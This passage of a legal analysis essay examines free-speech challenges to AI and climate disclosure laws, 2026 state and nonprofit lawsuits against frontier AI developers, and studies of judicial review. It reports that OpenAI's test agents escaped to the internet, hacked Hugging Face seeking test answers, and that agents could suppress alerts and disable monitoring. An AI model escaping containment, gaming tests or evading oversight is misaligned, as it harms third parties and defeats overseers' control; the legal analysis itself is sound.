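*Sanchez* is a preliminary ruling on who is likely to win. The trial court must now decide whether SB 253 can operate without Scope 3. If it cannot, the Scope 1 and 2 reporting requirements could be blocked too. Any petition for the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case was due by 23 November unless the court granted more time, and none was publicly known as of early December.

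### xAI and the training-data law

*X.AI v. Bonta* is the first of these disputes to involve a law about AI models. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must include details such as where the data came from, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

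xAI argued that AB 2013 violated its free-speech rights and would take its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law because the company had not shown that it was likely to win. On trade secrets, he criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" instead of explaining what was special about its own data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing, which made xAI's fears harder to credit.

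xAI appealed in May, calling the judge's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that AB 2013 served an important interest in transparency, as reported by Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026) writes in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The drug-price ruling was presumably *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld an Oregon law requiring manufacturers to report large price increases to the state and explain what contributed to them. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training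 data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November, and no later decision is known.

A narrow win for California would help a state defend a law requiring developers to publish facts about their models. It would be less help in defending compulsory risk assessments, because a developer can summarize its training data by describing what it has already done, without giving an opinion about danger.

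### SB 53 under these rulings

No court is known to have considered a free-speech challenge to SB 53, California's frontier AI law, so these cases can only help predict how its provisions would fare. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, whose laws copy much of SB 53.

Test results are the part of a compulsory risk assessment least vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. When OpenAI publishes Astra's virology score, it reports a fact about a product it is releasing. That is closer to a traditional product warning than a report of Scope 1 emissions is, so even a judge who shared Bennett's narrow view of commercial speech might accept it. A developer could reply that a virology score implies a danger it disputes, and that the state has chosen the alarming heading, as in *X Corp.* But SB 53 lets the developer pick the tests and explain why a high score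 is no cause for concern, whereas the glyphosate sellers had to deliver a warning they disagreed with.

The safety framework is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. The strongest defence of the requirement is that a framework describes how a company runs its own business, much as terms of service do, and that the company chooses the danger thresholds. Several developers had published frameworks before any law required one. A developer would answer that SB 53 makes it address ten subjects selected by the state, including thresholds for a catastrophe that it may consider far-fetched. In *X Corp.*, the court objected to this kind of requirement, under which companies had to restate their policies under official headings. California probably has the better argument, because a biological attack is much less a matter of political opinion than the definition of hate speech. A threshold for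 loss of human control would be harder to defend, because even specialists disagree about whether the danger is real.

The conclusion about catastrophic risk is the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. When Anthropic calls the risk of sabotage by its model "very low but not negligible", it makes a prediction, and arguably a value judgement about how much risk deserves attention. A developer could quote the *Sanchez* passages on SB 261 almost word for word. It could also use the reasoning on Scope 3, because many catastrophic scenarios depend on what a terrorist or a hacker does with the model after release.

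California could reply that SB 53 does not prescribe a conclusion, and that its text requires only a summary of assessments made under the company's own framework. It could also argue that "Anthropic rated this risk very low" is a fact about Anthropic, even if the rating itself is an opinion. This might not persuade a judge, since a large developer must have a framework and describe in it how it assesses risk. California would do better to emphasise what the assessments are about. SB 261 concerned how the world's response to climate change might affect companies' profits, whereas SB 53 concerns whether a company's own product could help to kill people. *NetChoice* left room for reports on risks unrelated to disfavoured speech, and governments have long required makers of drugs and pesticides to evaluate the dangers of what they sell.

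If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, California would easily show that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. It would have more trouble ruling out less restrictive alternatives and producing evidence that the assessments work. A developer could suggest that the state test models itself or publicise the system cards that companies already issue. California could answer that voluntary reports are inconsistent and hard to verify, but it made a similar argument for SB 261 and lost. It also has nothing like the studies that supported Scope 1 and 2 reporting, and nobody can yet measure whether published risk assessments make AI catastrophes less likely.

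Whether a risk rating counts as commercial speech would also affect SB 53's ban on misleading statements. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so California can punish it fairly easily. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and held that false statements do not lose protection merely because they are false. If a risk rating is noncommercial speech, a developer could invoke *Alvarez* even if it freely chose a misleading rating.

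### Judgement is useful but legally exposed

A legislature that wanted a law safe from free-speech challenges could require only test scores and records of what the developer did. Readers would learn Astra's virology score, but not whether OpenAI thought the score made the model dangerous or why it thought its safeguards were good enough. Most of the reasoning errors that courts found in the nuclear waste and glyphosate cases were in the step from evidence to conclusion, which such a law would not require developers to write down.

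Making assessments more rigorous can increase the constitutional risk. A legislature might reasonably want to define phrases such as "meaningful uplift" or require companies to estimate the probability of a disaster. Either change would make the assessment easier for a judge to test, but would also bring the law closer to the state-prescribed judgements in SB 261. SB 53 is easier to defend partly because it lets companies decide so much.

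Laws favoured by the right face the same problem. Oklahoma required proxy advisers, firms that tell shareholders how to vote, to disclose whether a recommendation against management rested on a written financial analysis of its costs and benefits. A federal judge blocked the law for two leading advisers on 31 October 2026, after similar rulings in Kansas, Indiana and Texas, according to a regulatory update by Simpson Thacher (2026). Whether a written analysis exists is a factual question, but the advisers had to answer it alongside an opinion. This suggests that even a modest duty to show one's reasoning can be vulnerable to a free-speech challenge.

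### Confidential reports and licences

SB 53 requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A state can argue that this is ordinary information-gathering, like requiring an accident report, and that nobody will think the company is speaking for the state. *Stolfi* supports this argument because it involved a requirement that drugmakers explain their price increases to officials.

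But confidentiality did not save the children's-safety assessments in *NetChoice*, which also went only to the state. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities confidentially name their major donors. That case concerned freedom of association, but it shows that a promise of confidentiality does not by itself make compelled disclosure constitutional, especially since California had accidentally published some of the charities' filings. Confidentiality probably improves the state's chances of defending AI assessments if officials use the information to prepare for emergencies, but it would help little if a report's stated purpose was to inform the public.

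Licensing might avoid much of the compelled-speech problem. In *Sanchez*, the majority suggested regulating emissions directly as a less restrictive alternative to SB 261. The equivalent for AI would be to ban the release of models that exceed a stated level of risk, or to require approval before release. Either rule would burden companies far more than SB 53 does, but it would regulate their conduct more than their speech. Developers would still have to submit a risk assessment with their application, as drug companies submit their trials. In *Nicopure Labs v. FDA* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a related requirement that e-cigarette makers get FDA approval before advertising their products as safer.

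Requiring a licence to release a model raises a different free-speech objection if the release is itself speech. A law that requires official permission before someone speaks is a prior restraint, and The Dispute Index notes that courts presume such laws unconstitutional. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption code online. A Ninth Circuit panel held that source code was speech and that the licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and never issued another.

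The case for giving a frontier model this protection is weaker because nobody can read its billions of numbers the way programmers read source code to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York accepted that code is speech but applied intermediate scrutiny to a rule aimed at what the code did. Courts would probably take a similar approach to a licence based on whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, but a licence that depended on the opinions in a chatbot's answers would be much harder to defend.

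If judges did treat a release as speech, any requirement for prior approval would need procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision and quick access to a court. Later cases forbid officials to grant or refuse permission without clear criteria. A licensing statute could meet these requirements with published standards and a deadline. The federal government's informal vetting of frontier models, which critics say has no published criteria or right of appeal, would be much more vulnerable to challenge. Anthropic could have raised this objection to the export-control order on Fable even if it could not challenge the order as arbitrary, but it would first have had to persuade a judge that a model is speech.

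## The 2026 lawsuits that ask judges to rule on frontier AI safety

Companies brought most of the free-speech cases to avoid having to write about risk. In 2026, states and campaign groups began going to court to argue that AI developers were not taking risk seriously enough. Several of these suits would require a judge to decide whether a developer's safeguards were good enough, though none is known to ask a judge to declare a published risk assessment inadequate. The plaintiffs rely heavily on what developers have said about their own technology. By early December 2026, no ruling on these safety claims had become public.

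### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when AI agents running on them escaped to the internet and attacked Hugging Face's website, where people share AI models and datasets. (An agent is software that uses a model to carry out tasks with little human direction.) California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Associated Press reports that they got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. They reached five customer datasets, and OpenAI later admitted that they had also compromised parts of its own research systems.

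The attack happened during the kind of testing that a pre-deployment risk assessment depends on. A law that requires an assessment before release does little about dangers that arise while the developer is still gathering evidence for it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, called the incident the most significant test so far of the company's governance. That governance includes a safety committee that can supposedly halt a release, but this power would not have stopped a pre-release test.

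### California's claims against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The state says that OpenAI had meanwhile assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, and that it had broken its own internal policies.

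The complaint also objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from models while experimenting with them. That allegation is weaker on its own, because a developer cannot find out what a model can do if the model refuses to try. The allegations about how OpenAI contained and monitored the models are stronger.

OpenAI admitted more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, Xinhua reports, citing the complaint. The gap could help California prove that OpenAI misled the public. But IBTimes UK cautions that the incidents were self-reported and are not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI may be able to show that most of the undisclosed ones were trivial. The state says it cannot tell whether they were, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

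California's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither was brought under SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the first claim, because the state's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" business practice. Press accounts of the complaint mention misleading statements and unauthorised access to other people's computers, but not SB 53.

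Bonta had good reasons to sue under older laws instead of SB 53. The attack killed and injured nobody, so it apparently fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. SB 53 lets him seek a civil penalty, whereas the older laws allow a judge to order changes. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), he wants OpenAI to be required to use secure test environments and monitoring systems. A deception claim is also easier under the Unfair Competition Law. He must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, and OpenAI cannot rely on SB 53's exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

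The state also wants $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be enormous if the court instead counted every person who received a misleading assurance. A California court counted violations that way in a case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants, and the penalty came to $302 million on appeal in 2022.

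OpenAI replied that the state seems to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI labs have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI also says it has been open about the incident and has cooperated with the state.

If the case goes to trial, a judge will probably decide it without a jury. In 2020 the California Supreme Court held that there is no right to one when the government seeks an injunction and penalties under the Unfair Competition Law.

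### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued first, on 1 June. Its complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). It also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. Most of the complaint concerns ChatGPT's effect on users. Florida had started a criminal investigation in April, after learning of allegations that the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University had used ChatGPT beforehand.

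On 28 September the state went much further and asked for a temporary injunction that would make OpenAI stop developing AI models without "independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). That would amount to a licensing system run by one county court. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that the motion was still pending in mid-November.

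Florida cited Altman's calls for an industry-wide slowdown to support its motion. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes the state's brief as saying the defendants "have publicly endorsed" the injunction. This argument is clever but not very convincing, because a company can want a rule for the whole industry without agreeing to stop while its competitors continue. OpenAI made much the same point in reply. It had also paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion, which makes an emergency order look less necessary, although the company could end the pause whenever it chose.

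A Florida judge would normally grant a temporary injunction only if the state was substantially likely to win, damages would not be enough, the harm would be irreparable and the order would serve the public interest. The Florida Attorney General asked the court in the June complaint to stop harmful practices "in the State of Florida". Evidence that ChatGPT harmed children there would support restrictions on how OpenAI offers ChatGPT to them, but would not obviously support an order about training models elsewhere.

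Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance, and they also cite the cyber incidents, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). On child safety, OpenAI says it has introduced protections for younger users and will keep improving them. The states also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

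Other states have questioned OpenAI but have not sued. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, announces a joint demand for information about the Hugging Face attack.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed the most ambitious of these suits on 12 November. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. The nonprofits argue that the companies cannot reliably control their models, have no realistic plan to prevent the resulting harm and should therefore have to stop. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026),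 the complaint calls five practices unlawful, including the development of artificial general intelligence.

Meta declined to comment, and no formal defence from any of the companies was public by early December.

The order each plaintiff wants determines how much of the science a judge would have to resolve.

| Plaintiff | Order sought | What the judge would have to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Secure testing and monitoring at OpenAI | Which precautions would have contained the agents |
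| Florida | No new OpenAI models without outside approval | Who counts as independent, and what they must approve |
| Eight states | No self-improving OpenAI models unless aligned with human values | What alignment means and what would prove it |
| Four nonprofits | No new models from five companies | Whether any further development is safe enough to be lawful |

California's order is the easiest to write and enforce because an inspector could check whether a test computer is connected to the internet. No accepted test exists for whether a model is aligned with human values, and courts generally refuse to enforce an injunction if the defendant cannot tell what would violate it.

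### The Midas Project's complaints about SB 53

SB 53 has led to public accusations but no known lawsuit. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project said that because of this rating, OpenAI's safety framework required extra protection in case the model acted on its own against the company's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without it.

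OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the measures only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not definitively prove this, since an earlier and less advanced model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, according to Fortune (2026). The group added that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release if they were unclear. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

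A judge would first have to decide what the framework meant. OpenAI wrote it and would want her to accept any reasonable reading the company offered. But SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks so that outsiders know what to expect, which is a good reason to read them as an informed outsider would. If she accepted OpenAI's reading, she would still have to examine the substance of the risk assessment to decide whether the model could work independently for long periods.

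The Midas Project has made a second accusation, about the release of Astra. The wording of the framework in force at the time would matter in the same way.

The Midas Project can send its evidence to the Attorney General, but only he can seek a penalty under SB 53. The group could instead sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let bank customers base such a claim on a federal statute even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under it. That precedent would help the Midas Project argue that it can sue even though SB 53 doesn't provide for private suits. But the group would also have to show that OpenAI's conduct had cost it money or property.

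### Who can sue over a disaster that has not happened

State attorneys general can sue without being injured themselves, so standing matters mainly for the nonprofits. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show an actual injury and a loss of money or property. The nonprofits allege that they lost resources they had to divert from their other work, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

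The nonprofits' theory of standing apparently relies on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had threatened to penalise doctors who sent patients outside its network. The association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours helping doctors respond, and the California Supreme Court held that this could be enough for standing, provided that the spending was separate from the cost of the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court set a much stricter rule for federal cases in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), holding that medical groups could not create standing by spending money to oppose an abortion drug. The nonprofits therefore have a much better chance of establishing standing in San Francisco's state court than they would in federal court.

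The nonprofits still have to connect their spending to the conduct they want to stop. In *Aetna*, the association's staff were responding to the policy it challenged. If Heat Initiative spent its money helping families whose children had been harmed by chatbots, the companies will argue that this spending is unrelated to developing a future superintelligence. The nonprofits would need to show that they also spent money because of that development, and would probably have to show this for each of the five defendants.

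### Whether a risk can be an unreasonable nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. California judges decide whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing its harm against the social value of the conduct that caused it.

Much therefore depends on how the judge describes the conduct. California describes it as unsafe testing. Under that description the state would almost certainly win, since unsafe testing has almost no value. OpenAI would describe it as testing models for dangerous abilities, which protects the public. The fairest question is how much useful testing OpenAI would have lost by using a more secure environment. A judge could answer that with ordinary evidence from engineers.

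The nonprofits challenge development as a whole, so a judge would have to weigh the industry's value. The companies could point to medical research and the economy. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

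Nuisance law can hold a company liable for knowingly creating a hazard. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a finding against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it could poison children. Other states are less receptive to such claims. The Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 because it thought nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products. The eight states that sued OpenAI could therefore get different rulings on the same claim.

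*Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) is a closer precedent for lawsuits over a feared future catastrophe than the lead-paint case, in which the poison was already in people's houses. State regulators had approved a chemical-waste site in Illinois, and its operator's experts thought it was safe. The village's experts feared that the waste would leak into groundwater, or that chemicals would mix and explode. Nobody had yet been hurt, but the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and remove the waste because serious harm was probable enough. Justice Ryan added that the more severe a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be before a court steps in.

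Ryan's rule would help anyone suing over AI catastrophe, but taken literally it has no obvious limit. If the possible harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability might justify an injunction against almost anything. A judge would want some evidence that the probability was real. The Wilsonville experts could more easily provide it because they knew which chemicals were in the ground and could explain how those chemicals would react. Experts on loss of control disagree about how it would happen as well as how likely it is.

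Judges may also decide that regulating an industry is not their job. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), eight states and other plaintiffs asked federal judges to cap five power companies' greenhouse gas emissions as a public nuisance. The US Supreme Court refused, mainly because Congress had given that decision to the EPA, and noted that judges lack an agency's scientific resources. No federal agency has comparable authority over frontier models, so the Court's main reason does not apply to them. But under a separate doctrine, California courts can decline an unfair-competition case that would require them to make complex economic policy. The nonprofits' suit is an obvious candidate for that doctrine. California's own suit is a much weaker one, because judges ordinarily handle requests like ordering one company to secure its test computers.

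### What developers' own words would prove

Evidence rules usually exclude statements made outside court, but they allow a party's own statements to be used against it. The nonprofits quote such statements freely, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Altman's remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Altman said that in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so it is weak evidence of what the company knows.

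The plaintiffs' best quotation may come from a financial document. On 10 November, Anthropic told potential investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund. Lawyers check such statements carefully, but the statements also tend to include remote dangers, because a company selling shares can be liable for leaving one out. This one shows that Anthropic thinks the possible harm is enormous, but it gives no probability.

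Anthropic could answer with its formal risk assessments, which rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". That rating is compatible with Amodei's 25% because it covers one model with its safeguards, whereas he was talking about the future of AI. If a judge had to decide whether to block the next model, the formal assessment would be more relevant than an executive's guess about that future, and she would need to know how well the tests supported it. Such a defence is probably the most direct way for one of these suits to bring a risk assessment before a court, and it would allow the plaintiffs to question the people who wrote the assessment.

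California's complaint relies on recent technical reports, including OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. These findings are more specific than executives' predictions, and they undermine the claim that oversight was constant. But a discovery made in October doesn't prove what OpenAI knew in July. Plaintiffs also generally can't use precautions that a company adopted after an accident to prove that it was negligent before, so OpenAI's new, more isolated test environments would be of limited use to the state.

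### Industry custom in negligence

To prove negligence, Florida would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm. Companies accused of negligence often reply that they did what everyone else in their industry does. OpenAI's statement that every major lab has the same problem would be a start to such a defence, but OpenAI would also have to show that its precautions were common, not just the danger.

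Even a company that followed industry custom could lose. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats sailed into a storm off New Jersey and lost the coal barges they were towing. Radio forecasts would have warned them, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug owners did not supply one. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that receivers were cheap and plainly useful and that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Following custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it.

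Industry custom deserves less weight than usual for frontier AI because so few companies set it. They also compete to release models quickly, so each has a reason to settle for precautions that do not slow it down. But custom can be strong evidence against a developer. If a rival ran the same tests on computers with no internet connection, OpenAI could hardly argue that doing so was impractical.

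In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose isolating a test completely would cost $2 million and prevent a 10% chance of an attack causing $50 million in damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so skipping the precaution would be negligent. If the chance were 2%, the expected loss would be $1 million, and skipping it would not be negligent. California's allegation that agents had already escaped in the weeks before July would matter a great deal here, because each earlier escape should have raised OpenAI's estimate of the probability. Nobody has a comparable record from which to estimate the probability of a pandemic or loss of human control.

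### What the first rulings will decide

OpenAI's first step in California could be a demurrer, a motion arguing that the complaint would fail even if everything in it were true. A ruling for the state would therefore mean only that the law covers the alleged conduct, not that OpenAI was careless. A ruling for OpenAI could matter more, because a holding that experimental testing can't be a public nuisance would also weaken the nonprofits' case. A single trial judge's decisions do not bind other courts, so an authoritative answer could take years even in California.

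The broadest suits may give a misleading picture, because a judge who refuses to freeze all AI development could still accept a narrower claim that one company tested one model carelessly. California may also settle with OpenAI before any judge weighs the evidence. A settlement could require better containment or outside inspections. If the parties made it part of a court judgment, a judge could punish OpenAI for breaking it without deciding whether the original testing was unlawful.

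## Studies that measure what judicial review changes

Until the lawsuits of 2026 produce rulings, the best measurements of how courts treat risk assessments come from suits against government agencies, mostly under NEPA, the environmental-review statute. Researchers know fairly well how often agencies win these suits and how long the suits last. They know much less about whether losing changes an agency's decision, and even less about how agencies change their behavior because they expect a judge to review their work.

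### How often agencies win

Two of the largest counts come from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to reduce NEPA litigation. Its analysts, with lawyers from the firm Holland & Knight, collected appeals from 2013 to 2022 for *Understanding NEPA Litigation*. *The Procedural Hangover* added trial court cases.

Lawyers started new counts of NEPA cases after May 2025, when the Supreme Court, in *Seven County*, told judges to defer more to agencies. Carlton Fields' *NEPA* (2025) covers the first ten weeks after the ruling, and WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) covers the first year. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner reviewed the 2025 federal appeals in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, and Danko, Smith and colleagues compared the appeals from before and after the ruling in *2025 NEPA Case Law Update*.

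| Count | Cases | Share the agencies won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakthrough Institute, 2013–2022 | 387 appeals | About 80% |
| Breakthrough Institute, follow-up | More than 1,400, in trial and appeal courts | About 74% |
| Danko and colleagues, 2025 before *Seven County* | 16 appeals | 56% |
| Danko and colleagues, 2025 after *Seven County* | 12 appeals | 92% |
| Carlton Fields, to 6 August 2025 | 17 rulings | 82% |
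| WilmerHale, first year after *Seven County* | Several dozen rulings | Over 80% |

The rise from 56% to 92% is large, but the later figure covers only twelve cases and would have been 75% if two had gone the other way. Danko (2026) has since reported that agencies won all of the few federal appeals decided in 2026 up to the time of her talk. The broader counts, which include trial courts, are close to the previous decade's 80%.

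In the first Breakthrough study, an average of 4.2 years passed between an agency's publication of its environmental review and the end of the appeal. The institute treats similar figures for energy projects as delay caused by litigation, which can overstate the delay because the period starts before anyone sues and a project can often go ahead during the case. Schifman (2026), in *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, describes a power line across Virginia's James River that Dominion Energy switched on three days before an appeals court ruled that the government should have studied it further. A trial judge later let the line keep running. Time in court, reported in the follow-up study, is a better measure of the litigation itself. The median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 7% spent more than six years.

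### What a win rate leaves out

*Seven County* made NEPA suits harder to win but barely changed the broader win rates, most likely because claimants choose which cases to bring. Suppose environmental groups file 50 suits a year and win ten, or 20%. If courts became more deferential and rejected half of those ten winning claims, the groups would win five of the same 50 suits, or 10%. But if the groups stopped filing the 25 weakest suits, they would win five of 25, so the win rate would still be 20% even though the courts were correcting half as many errors.

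Environmental groups seem to be adjusting. In November 2025 they told Inside EPA that they had become more cautious about which cases to bring (*Environmentalists Reassess NEPA Strategy After String Of Court Losses*, 2025).

The same problem affects studies of deference in general. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used language models to code a large set of court cases and found no consistent link between the deference rule in force and how often agencies won. Yet Schuck and Elliott found that appeals courts upheld about 71% of agency decisions shortly before *Chevron* in 1984 and 81% the year after. If litigants need time to adjust to a new rule, one would expect a jump that later fades, although judges may also care less about the official standard than lawyers assume.

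Eric Biber, a law professor, criticised both Breakthrough studies on these grounds. In Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA*, he pointed out that a study of appeals misses cases that settle earlier, some of which challengers may regard as victories. The follow-up still missed suits that produced no decision in the Westlaw legal database. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) adds that the threat of a suit may have improved or worsened many projects that nobody challenged. I think Biber is right that the win rates do not support the institute's conclusion that NEPA suits mostly obstruct projects without improving them.

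The share of decisions that reach court depends heavily on which decisions are counted. Ruple and Race, in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, examined 1,499 federal court decisions and estimated that only one in 450 NEPA decisions, most of them routine, led to litigation. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* followed 355 major projects that completed a federal environmental study between 2010 and 2018. Of those that needed a full impact statement, 28% faced a lawsuit before development, as did nearly two-thirds of the solar projects. If a public body had to approve frontier models, its decisions would be few and controversial, so the second study is probably the better guide.

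None of these counts includes mistakes that an agency avoided because it expected a lawsuit. William Pedersen, an EPA lawyer, wrote in 1975 that judicial review gave colleagues who cared about well-reasoned decisions a way to influence those who did not. This is one insider's impression, but it suggests how an enforceable duty could give a developer's safety staff more influence even if no case reaches court.

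### What happens after an agency loses

A court that finds a flaw in an agency's decision usually remands it, meaning it sends the decision back to the agency. In *To the Chevron Station*, Schuck and Elliott (1990) examined whether remands actually control what agencies do next, as most administrative lawyers had assumed. According to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, their research on cases from the 1980s found that agencies made major changes after 40% of remands.

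Combined with the Breakthrough figures, this suggests that about one suit in ten substantially changes the decision, if challengers win a quarter of their suits and 40% of those wins lead to a major change. The estimate combines different periods and kinds of case, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The rulings also may not have caused the changes, because a new administration may have taken over in the meantime and wanted a different policy anyway.

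Remands can also be slow. Daugirdas quotes Schuck and Elliott's finding that agencies completed almost two-thirds of the remands from 1984–85 within a year, but that one in ten was still pending almost five years later.

Ridgway (2018) reached a bleaker conclusion about the federal court that hears veterans' appeals, which sends most cases back so that the Board of Veterans' Appeals can explain its decisions better. Years of data indicated that these remands brought neither better results for veterans nor useful changes to the system. The Board may find it easy to add a few paragraphs and reach the same result, whereas an agency reopening a regulation must often consult the public again. If a court only asked an AI regulator to explain its approval more fully, the regulator might also add to its explanation without changing its conclusion.

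An AI product may stay on the market while its risk assessment is rewritten. WilmerHale found that since *Seven County*, judges have tended to send flawed environmental reviews back without cancelling the approvals that relied on them.

### Judges' politics and knowledge of science

Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, studied appeals court rulings from 1996 to 2006 on whether decisions by the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board were arbitrary or lacked evidence. Democratic appointees were far more likely to reject conservative agency decisions than liberal ones, and Republican appointees did the reverse. The pattern was stronger when presidents of the same party had appointed all three judges on a panel. Miles and Sunstein did not think politics dominated the votes, but had "grave doubts" that this kind of review was a neutral safeguard. In *Depoliticizing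 Administrative Law*, they reported the same pattern when judges interpret statutes.

The Environmental Law Institute's *Judging NEPA* covered 325 cases from January 2001 to June 2004 and found that plaintiffs' success rates differed greatly depending on which party's president had appointed the judge. In trial courts, environmental plaintiffs won 59% of the time before Democratic appointees and 28% before Republican appointees. Plaintiffs with industry or development goals won 14% of the time before Democratic appointees and 58% before Republican appointees. Regional differences may explain some of this gap, since courts with more Republican appointees may also hear different kinds of cases. But to explain all of it, those differences would have to both help industry plaintiffs and hurt environmental plaintiffs in those courts.

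These studies suggest that a vague standard such as "unreasonable risk" leaves room for a judge's own views. They cannot predict which judges would be stricter with AI developers, because the politics of AI do not yet follow party lines so neatly. California's Democratic attorney general and Florida's Republican one have both sued OpenAI. The first rulings in those cases will come from single trial judges, with no colleagues from the other party to moderate their views.

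Judges' grasp of statistics is a separate problem. In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check expert evidence before admitting it, partly by asking whether a theory can be tested and how often a method gives wrong answers. Many states adopted similar rules. Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges for *Asking the gatekeepers* (2001). Most supported having judges screen expert evidence, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (whether evidence could prove a theory wrong) and only 4% of error rates.

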